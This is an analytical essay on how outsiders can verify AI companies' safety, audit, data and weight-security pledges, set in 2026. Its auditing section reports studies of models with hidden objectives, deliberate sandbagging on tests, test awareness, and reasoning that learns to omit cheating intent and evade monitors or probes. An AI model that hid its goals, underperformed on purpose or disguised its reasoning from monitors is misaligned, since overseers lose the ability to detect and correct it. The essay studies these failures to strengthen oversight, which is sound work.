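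Later experiments made the search harder or automated it. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent look for the same planted objective. The agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many parallel investigations.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to disclose it when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that only generate varied prompts and read the replies. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator. Behaviours learned from documents were easier to detect than those learned from examples, which suggests that the 2025 teams had a relatively easy case.

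In December 2025, AISI published the results of a game that tested whether researchers could detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. One group of researchers prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another group tried ten detection methods but could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. A little extra training on the task did bring out the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

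These detection rates indicate how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose that, before an audit, an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the audit finds 42% of such objectives and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 6.1%:

(0.10 × 0.58) / (0.10 × 0.58 + 0.90) ≈ 0.061.

At a detection rate of 13%, the chance falls only to 8.8%, and at 90% it would fall to 1.1%. The calculation is optimistic because the 42% detection rate comes from an objective that researchers planted, and nobody has measured the rate for objectives that arise by accident.

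### When training spoils the evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives developers another source of evidence about a model's intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik et al., 2025) recommended that companies invest in reading this text, but warned that doing so misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers showed how easily training can make a model's written reasoning unreliable as evidence of its intentions. When they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

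Interpretability tools could also become less reliable when companies use them in training. If a company trains a model until a deception probe stops raising alarms, the model may have become more honest, or it may now represent deception in a way the probe can't detect. Before relying on a probe, an auditor therefore needs to know whether the company used it in training. Keeping some probes that the company has never seen would also help.

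A promise not to train on a model's reasoning is much easier to check than a promise about the model's goals, because it concerns what the company did. An auditor can read the training code and see which text the scoring program received.

Some researchers are trying to make models' written reasoning more useful through training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning is informative about the output that follows, without using a monitor or labelling any reasoning as bad. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and the reasoning improved in all three. The method does not directly reward a model for leaving out an incriminating thought, but it still puts pressure on the text, so whoever checks the result should use a measure that was not used in training.

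Such work is becoming more urgent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that frontier models are getting harder to monitor (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026), and Pachocki and colleagues expect written reasoning to reveal less as models improve (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

### Which claims interpretability can settle

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. For years the team mainly aimed to explain completely how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. That has proved difficult, so the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting bad intentions that a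 model does not put into words. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Lewis Smith and colleagues.

Translating activations into text has worked better, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. But the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, even though Anthropic has the weights, the training data and many of the field's leading researchers. An outside auditor usually has less of all three, so would have little basis for certifying a model mainly with these tools.

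For a checker with access to the weights, the position at the end of 2026 is roughly this:

| Claim | What interpretability can do now |
|---|---|
| A named probe gave a stated result on this model | Confirm it, by running the probe again |
| A certain feature causes a certain behaviour | Confirm it for the prompts tested, by changing the feature |
| The model has a particular hidden objective | Often confirm it once somebody has found it, by predicting new behaviour and testing the prediction |
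| Test awareness did not improve the model's results | Make it more or less likely, by suppressing the awareness and testing again |
| The model does not deceive, or has no hidden objective | Make it more or less likely |

A checker can confirm only narrow claims about a model's goals, or claims that the model has a fault. One well-documented case is enough to show that a model deceives, but to show that it never does, a checker would need a tool that recognises every form of deception, and evidence that the tool works on traits that nobody deliberately trained into the model. The table omits the general claim that a model is "aligned" because, like the 2023 promise to protect children, it is too vague to test.

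Anthropic states its claims about hidden misalignment as likelihoods. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. The argument combines several kinds of evidence, some of it weaker than that conclusion. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately adversarial training, for example, support only the claim that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". The report also acknowledges that models may be aware of being tested more often than Anthropic believes. An auditor could check that Anthropic ran each experiment and reported it accurately, but auditors with the same files could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence as a whole justifies "very unlikely".

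## Access pledges: what outside auditors see and can conclude

A pledge to give outside evaluators access may mean a week of sending questions to a chatbot or three months of reading a company's internal records. To judge the pledge, readers need to know which models, files and people the evaluators could reach, and who decided what they could publish.

### Four depths of access

Anyone can test a model through the chat window or programming interface (API) that customers use. The tester sees how the finished product behaves, including its filters. Suppose a model would usefully answer 60% of a set of dangerous questions, and a filter stops 95% of those answers. The tester gets useful answers to 3% of the questions, and could get the same result from an unfiltered model that knew very little about the subject. The difference between the two models matters if someone bypasses the filter or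 steals the weights.

If the company provides a version of the model without its safeguards, the evaluator can measure the 60% directly and work out how much protection the filter adds. An evaluator with the weights can also hash them, retrain the model to stop refusing, or use interpretability tools to look for signs of deception.

Auditors learn little about a company by testing its model. They can't tell from the model whether the company finished its safety tests before release, whether managers overruled the safety team, or whether staff are already using a more capable model. To check these things, auditors need company records and interviews with staff. Some auditors get these without running the model.

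METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has had several of these kinds of access at Anthropic alone. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible, and ran a few tests. Most of its evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. A lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report.

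Even a review of documents can find real faults. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

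An auditor can agree with a company's conclusion and still find that the company failed to support it. If METR had reported only that it agreed, readers would have missed the more useful half of its review.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit gives. The levels depend on how much the auditor has to take on trust and how much of the company the audit covers. For a company that claims its filters block help with biological weapons, the levels might apply as follows.

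| Level | What the auditor does | What could escape | Possible conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | False or missing information; risks elsewhere in the company | "The filter blocked 97% of our requests, on the system as the company described it" | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and looks at risks across the company | Careful deception that records and staff both support | "Records and interviews agree that the filter covers every public product" | $1 million or more |
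| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted and examines the full range of systems and processes | Deception by a company that controls much of the evidence | "We confirmed this independently, including for models in internal use" | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | Dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for | "The company could not have hidden an unfiltered product from us" | Several million dollars a year |

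Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice in AI and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They did not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 technically or organisationally feasible yet. To rule out a secret training run, for instance, an auditor would need a complete account of the company's chips, which nobody can yet produce.

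Findings at a higher level do not necessarily stay valid for longer. Companies change their models and filters constantly, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If the company in the table replaced its filter a week after the audit, the 97% figure would no longer apply.

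Access has grown since January. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and OpenAI announced its own embedded assessments a month later.

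These arrangements resemble AAL-2 more than any higher level. Employees see a lot, but their employer chooses what to show them, and a company that wanted to deceive its evaluators could hide a project from both groups. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

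### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what more auditors can learn from deeper access. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI in the research.

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR could see unreleased models' benchmark scores, study Anthropic's internal measurements of training and ask its researchers what the figures meant, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR also saw data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, or roughly half a year of one person's time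 in total.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated the ratio at 1.9 on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the ratio to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

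METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this very uncertain. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR was more confident that growth in training compute was not the cause. They also report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade and not extend to "messy" work.

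This analysis required more than public information. Brinsa says it was valuable to know when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. With those dates, METR could place models the company never released on the same timeline as those it sold. Anyone tracking only product launches would miss models that were already helping with research inside the company.

Testing a model through an API gives a narrower view. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) used API access and some company information to study an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. By 23 September, METR had concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research and development. METR refers readers to the November assessment for the wider effect of AI on Anthropic's research.

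But most of the evidence for that assessment came from Anthropic, the company under study. According to Brinsa, METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models for the assessment, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR got more access than it expected, which is a good sign, but it might not have noticed if a set of scores was never mentioned. Under the strict definition of verification, this careful analysis of Anthropic's evidence only partly counts as a check on it.

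### What the public could read

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the assessment. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

A company could plausibly have a safety reason to redact a detailed account of how it doubled its rate of progress, since the account would help competitors do the same. But the same details are also commercially valuable, and a reader can't tell which concern led to the redaction. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report while giving the full one to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. Somebody with authority over the company would then at least see the evidence.

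METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. So readers know they are taking much of the assessment on METR's word. Even the full evidence would not have settled everything, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

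Other reviews were redacted less heavily. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR's pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assesses the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR noted it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions.

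A veto over publication can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. If a company commissions five reviews and blocks the two most critical, the public sees three honest, fairly favourable ones. Announcing each review before it starts would let the public notice if one went missing.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall figure above two plausible. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

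The company's central estimate was a factor of 1.97, which is below two, so an auditor who checked only whether the public sentence agreed with that estimate would have passed it. But a reader would probably have imagined about 1.3 or 1.5. Chan and Huamani report that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

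The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November.

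Finding this required access to the private report. The review is also a reason for auditors to check whether a claim gives readers the right impression, as well as whether each sentence is literally true.

### The accord's undefined auditor

The auditor clause of the September 2026 White House accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). A company could therefore keep the pledge by giving a demanding evaluator months of access, or by hiring the firm that helped design its controls, agreeing on a narrow scope and receiving a favourable report.

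The dates agreed in December do little to help because they include no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on time, have no findings to show two years later, and still be within the terms.

Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The article's remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would probably bring such firms more business. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several contributors with a similar interest, because they work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR. These interests don't make the criticism wrong, and readers can confirm from the accord's public text that the definitions are missing.

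There is also a decent case for starting with loose requirements for auditors. The work needs people who understand how models behave and people who know how to test a company's controls and records. Desai acknowledges that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Requiring accredited audit firms might have excluded research groups like METR, while most of the firms that know how to examine a company's records might have been excluded if the accord had required research experience.

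Standards written before anyone has much practice can also reward the wrong things. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind changes in the industry. A loose clause lets the six signatories try different evaluators and methods, and later standards can build on what worked. The companies also had only three months to find auditors, in a field that Brundage and colleagues say needs to grow rapidly.

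That argument is stronger for audit methods than for auditor independence. Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether an AI agent will sabotage its developer's safety monitoring. But other professions have long experience with auditors who check their own work or depend on one client, and the accord could have borrowed those professions' rules. A loose start also gives a company that has found an undemanding auditor a reason to resist a stricter definition later.

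### Who pays the auditor

Suppose an audit firm earns $200,000 in profit on each annual audit, and its client has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. The firm can expect nine more audits. If a critical report would cut the chance of the next renewal to 50%, with later renewals back at 90%, the firm can expect only five. The report would therefore cost the firm four expected audits, or $800,000 in profit, even if nobody at the client ever mentions the contract.

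Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that standard terms of engagement keep companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

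If a common fund paid for the audits and somebody other than the company chose the auditor, auditors would no longer risk their next contract by writing a critical report. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of all six signatories of the accord would cost $6 million a year. That is a small sum for companies of this size, so the obstacle is agreeing on who runs the fund.

METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they provide access and tokens (free use of their models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. But an evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access can still lose that access by criticizing the company. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator whose main work requires access to a few companies might struggle to meet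 the operational criterion.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. As evidence of closeness, SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. The essay argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

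METR's work since the essay appeared in September weakens the first charge. In November, the same month Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company had understated its acceleration. A captured evaluator would have softened or delayed the finding. The other two charges are stronger. Two and a half people can't monitor an entire frontier developer, and Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors leaves out that supervisors have legal powers and that a bank can't dismiss them.

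### Thirty days with the government

Government reviewers don't depend on the company for fees or repeat business. Fortune reported that the US framework of August 2026 lets officials hold a model in a secure environment for up to 30 days before its release. Officials with security clearances could test it against classified knowledge of weapons that a company or non-profit may not have.

Holding the model in a controlled environment helps with one problem from evaluation pledges, because reviewers can be sure they are testing a single, fixed version. They would still need a hash, or something like it, to show that customers later receive that version. Thirty days is longer than the ten business days METR had with Mythos 5.1, but much shorter than the eleven weeks it had with Anthropic's records and staff. Thirty days may be enough to look for dangerous abilities, but testing a model does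 not show how its developer makes decisions.

The public will find it hard to judge these reviews, because the government has kept the rules private. If a model comes out after 30 days, outsiders can't tell whether it passed a demanding test or the time ran out. A company could call the model government-reviewed in either case.

A review before release also comes late for the risk that METR studied at Anthropic, because a model can begin to speed up research on the day employees get access to it. If the company keeps a model for its own use, officials might never see it.

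## Data pledges: user data, retention and model-weight security

AI companies make four main promises about data. They say they will not train models on users' conversations, will delete those conversations after a set time, will keep staff from reading them, and will guard their models' weights against theft. All four are claims that nobody improperly holds or uses a copy of the conversations or weights.

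It is hard to prove that a company has kept a data pledge, because copying a file takes seconds and leaves the original unchanged. A million conversations of ten kilobytes each take up ten gigabytes and fit on a memory card. A secret training run is easier to detect because it needs a building full of chips. If a company trains a model on a scientist's unpublished draft, nothing in the finished model shows where its knowledge came from.

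A company can also break these promises by accident, while sincerely telling the public that it does not keep users' data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives several examples. A new version of an AI service may start logging more than the old one did. An engineer looking for a fault may record thousands of users' requests, and an administrator backing up a server during an outage may copy personal data along with everything else.

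The protection a pledge offers also depends on its wording. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of an article in *Science*, points out that a ban on training does not necessarily rule out other uses, such as analysing conversations in bulk after removing names. A company could learn from such an analysis that specialists were close to a breakthrough, without reading any individual manuscript. If only a dozen people work on a problem, removing their names may do little to hide their identities. Deleting a conversation also may not erase every copy immediately.

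The terms can also vary between a company's products. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business products by default. Two colleagues who paste in the same draft may therefore have different protection, depending on which type of account each uses.

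### A server that outsiders can check

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The company cannot protect these requests as it protects messages between two phones, because the model has to read the text to answer it. Apple instead tried to build servers that cannot keep or reveal what they read, and to let outsiders check this. A request goes through five steps:

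1. Apple enters hashes of all the servers' software in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection. It also publishes the software for inspection.
2. When a server starts, it loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. A secure enclave holds the server's private keys.
3. Before sending anything, the user's phone checks the server's certificate and its signed statement of which software it is running. If the hashes do not match an entry in the log, the phone sends nothing.
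4. The phone encrypts the request so that only a few servers it has checked can read it. The machines that pass the request along do not have the keys.
5. The server returns the answer and deletes the request.

Apple left out the usual tools for running a data centre, including remote login and general-purpose logging. Staff receive only a fixed list of measurements. The server also encrypts its disk with a random key that it never saves. It creates a new key at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

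A company that encrypts each customer's conversations with a separate key can delete them by destroying that key, which also makes every encrypted backup unreadable. An auditor then has to track one key instead of an unknown number of copies. The method doesn't remove copies that somebody decrypted earlier.

Apple also tried to stop attackers from targeting a particular person. Requests don't include the user's identity, and a relay run by another company hides the user's internet address. If an attacker controlled 10 of 10,000 servers and each phone picked three at random, the attacker could read about 0.3% of requests but could not choose whose requests they were.

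### What the phone's check proves

The phone's check establishes which code the server loaded, but researchers have to study that code to learn whether it deletes the request. Apple promised to publish each version within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if updates became available, so a phone may send data to software that nobody outside Apple has inspected yet. The log still deters cheating, because researchers could use the logged hash to detect whether Apple later published a harmless program in place of the one that ran.

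The check also relies on the hardware having been built honestly and on the enclave working. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors a further inspection at the data centre. Users have to trust the people who build and inspect the servers. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in secure hardware, and an attacker who can physically handle a machine has more ways to exploit them. Apple's design accounts for the possibility that an attacker extracts data from a server, which is one reason it makes individual users hard to target.

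The server's signature does not cover what an app does with the answer once it is back on the phone, or data the user sends to another service. If the user pastes the same letter into an ordinary chatbot, that chatbot's operator may keep it for years.

Within those limits, this is far better evidence than a sentence in a privacy policy. Apple has to prove only that the server gave nobody a way to copy the data, not that nobody copied it.

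In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's own security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a new permanent ledger lists every Google machine in the system. Components that could leak user data now also need attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or careless vendor should be unable to fake the result for those components. In the Gemini evaluation pilot, by contrast, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. Google Cloud says that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

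Apple said it would phase in its full protections during a summer preview. A user in the first week therefore had less protection than the finished design offers, and anyone checking the promise would need to know when each part took effect.

Other companies have built similar systems. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute that November. Both send requests to protected servers that the user's device checks first. At launch, both covered selected features but not the companies' main chatbots.

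Companies have decent reasons to be slow in extending this to everything. Staff who cannot read conversations will find it harder to fix faults or notice someone planning an attack, and the companies have also promised to watch for misuse. A company could run a misuse detector inside the protected server and let only flagged conversations out. Users could then check which detector was running, but publishing its code might help people evade it.

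### Looking for the data inside a model

Most existing promises not to train on user data cover services without such protection. Outsiders can sometimes look for evidence in the model itself. A membership inference test estimates whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. It relies on models' tendency to predict text from their training data a little better than similar text outside it.

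Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers were wrong to judge these tests by average accuracy, because a test can score well on average without being able to identify any single text with confidence. They proposed measuring how much of the training data a test catches when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of other texts. Most earlier tests did poorly on this measure, and their own test was ten times as powerful.

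Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can be too high. Suppose a test with that rate detects 5% of the texts a company trained on, and someone runs it on 10,000 unpublished drafts, of which the company used 100. The test flags 5 of those 100 and about 10 of the other 9,900, so about two-thirds of the flagged drafts were never used. A negative result is also weak evidence. If an outsider thought there was a 10% chance that the company had used a particular draft, a negative result would lower that only to 9.6%.

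*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can be added to existing tests of whether a text was used in training, to limit the expected share of false flags. With a limit of 10%, an average of at most 5 in every 50 flagged texts would be flagged wrongly. This would help a publisher estimate how much of its archive a company had used. It would help a single author less, since nobody would know which flags were wrong.

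All these figures depend on the tester knowing the false-alarm rate. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that testers usually don't know this rate for a real model. To measure it, they would need to know how the model would have treated the text if the developer had not trained on it, and nobody is going to retrain a frontier model without the text to find out. Similar texts are a poor substitute because they may be easier or harder to predict for unrelated reasons.

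*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble something in the training data. A company accused in court could demonstrate this and discredit the auditor, even if the accusation was true.

An author can avoid these problems by planting a random marker, called a canary, before sharing a draft. Suppose she writes 1,000 equally plausible versions of a sentence, picks one at random and puts it in the text. If the developer did not train on the draft, the model has no reason to prefer her version to the other 999. When her version ranks among the k that the model predicts best, out of N, the chance of a false accusation is

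k/N.

If the planted marker ranks first among 1,000 versions, the odds of that happening by chance are 1 in 1,000. Three independent markers that each rank in the top tenth give the same odds. But the author has to plant the markers in advance and needs to see the probability the model assigns to each version, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. A model may also fail to learn a sentence that appeared only once in its training data, so a poor ranking doesn't prove that the company kept the text out of training.

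The 2024 paper accepts two other kinds of proof: a watermark, which is a random pattern spread through the text, and extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a passage it could hardly have guessed. Neither would detect that a model had learned a scientist's idea but not the wording.

A company could offer better evidence by publishing a hash of its whole training set before training starts, letting an auditor search the set later, and letting the auditor re-run random stretches of the training to check that the declared data produced the model. This detects large lies much more reliably than small ones. If a stolen draft appeared in only one of 10,000 stretches, an auditor who re-ran 60 of them would have a 0.6% chance of including that one.

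### The dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and found an unusual pattern in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a known enzyme, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knows what the new system does.

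Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published the work but had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting papers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team had no access to them.

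Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot show that it did. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he thinks it more likely that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic's account implies. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that he has nevertheless stopped using Claude.

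The similarity between the two findings is weak evidence of copying. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." A membership test on Mestre's drafts would also be unreliable, because Claude may well have been trained on published papers about related enzymes and so could predict the drafts well even if they weren't in its training data.

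Better evidence probably exists, and most of it is in Anthropic's hands.

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A search of the training data for passages from Mestre's drafts | Whether the declared data contained them | Undeclared data; text based on the drafts but worded differently |
| Access logs, and a test of the biology team's accounts | Whether the team could open users' conversations, and whether the logs show anyone doing so | Unlogged access; a tip from a colleague |
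| The agents' instructions and complete records | How much people guided the search, and which files the agents opened | What Claude had already learned in training |
| The same search by a model trained before Mestre shared his work | If it finds the pattern, that Claude did not need his drafts | If it fails, whether it was simply a weaker model |
| Mestre's dated drafts, read by a neutral biologist | Whether the two findings match, and when his team had theirs | Whether Anthropic learned anything from them |

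Searching the training data would address Mestre's main worry most directly. It would be much easier than a general audit because the auditor would know exactly which passages to look for. But unless Anthropic recorded a hash of the data before the dispute, the auditor would need other records to show that the company had not removed anything since.

Anthropic's published technical report describes a first phase of the search "without human intervention" and a second in which people directed the analysis, as Bot Mutiny notes. An outsider could use the full records to check that description, but not to determine what Claude knew before the search began.

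A similar dispute at OpenAI the same month shows why the scope of a denial matters. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked for almost a year on problems related to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its own agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem itself. Buckmaster had asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their sessions. According to his statement, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI told him that the model "did not look up user data" but did not answer the question about training.

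At a press briefing that day, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof" (Howlett, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Yet in its first written account, OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models, according to Popular AI. By 11 September, a spokesperson had told Australia's ABC that it was impossible for Buckmaster's prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, including through training. theHigherGeometer (2026), who quoted the statement on Mastodon, asked about all the earlier work.

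All of these statements could be true. The last one covers the weeks around the mathematicians' breakthrough on 15 August but not most of their project. Records of when OpenAI collected its training data could support the two-month claim. An auditor would need these records for several versions of the model, because OpenAI brought in newer ones during the search while training continued.

### Guarding the weights

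Proof that a company protects its model weights can help someone steal them. A list of employees with access to the weights is also a list of people to bribe or threaten, and published alarm rules show an attacker how to avoid triggering them. This is a fair reason for some of the nondisclosure behind the White House signatories' 17% average score for weight security. The absence of known thefts doesn't prove much either, since a government that had stolen a model would have good reason to use it secretly.

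But companies can safely publish some of their defences. Apple publishes its server software and pays people who find flaws in it, because the protection is supposed to work even against someone who knows the design. An AI company could also publish a limit on how much data can leave its data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the data centre can send out only 20 gigabytes a day, mostly answers to customers, a thief who secretly used half of that would need 100 days to copy the model. Knowing the limit wouldn't make the theft faster. An auditor could test the limit, and the company could still keep its alarm rules secret.

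An outside team can test some security pledges by trying to break into the company's systems, then report the details only to the company and perhaps a government agency. The public would need to know who did the test, how long they had, which systems they could attack and whether the company fixed what they found. Otherwise, a company could claim to have passed an independent security test after a few hours of testing on its website alone. Failed break-ins are also limited evidence of security. If a serious gap exists and each of three teams independently has a 30% chance of finding it, there is still a 34% chance that all three will miss it. A foreign intelligence service may have better tools and more patience than any of them.

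Apple's practice of logging a hash first and publishing the software later would work here too. A company could log a hash of its full security assessment today and release the document in a few years, after replacing the defences it describes. The release would come too late to help protect today's weights, but managers would know that any false statement in the assessment would eventually become public.

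The risk of helping thieves is a good reason for a company not to publish its defences, but it does not justify turning away a trustworthy reviewer who would keep the details secret.

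## Arms control: agreements signed before they could be checked

On 3 July 1974, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not come into force until December 1990, but both governments said they would keep to the limit from the end of March 1976, before either had ratified it. For more than 14 years the limit worked much like a voluntary pledge, and for most of that time the US government said the Soviet Union was probably breaking it.

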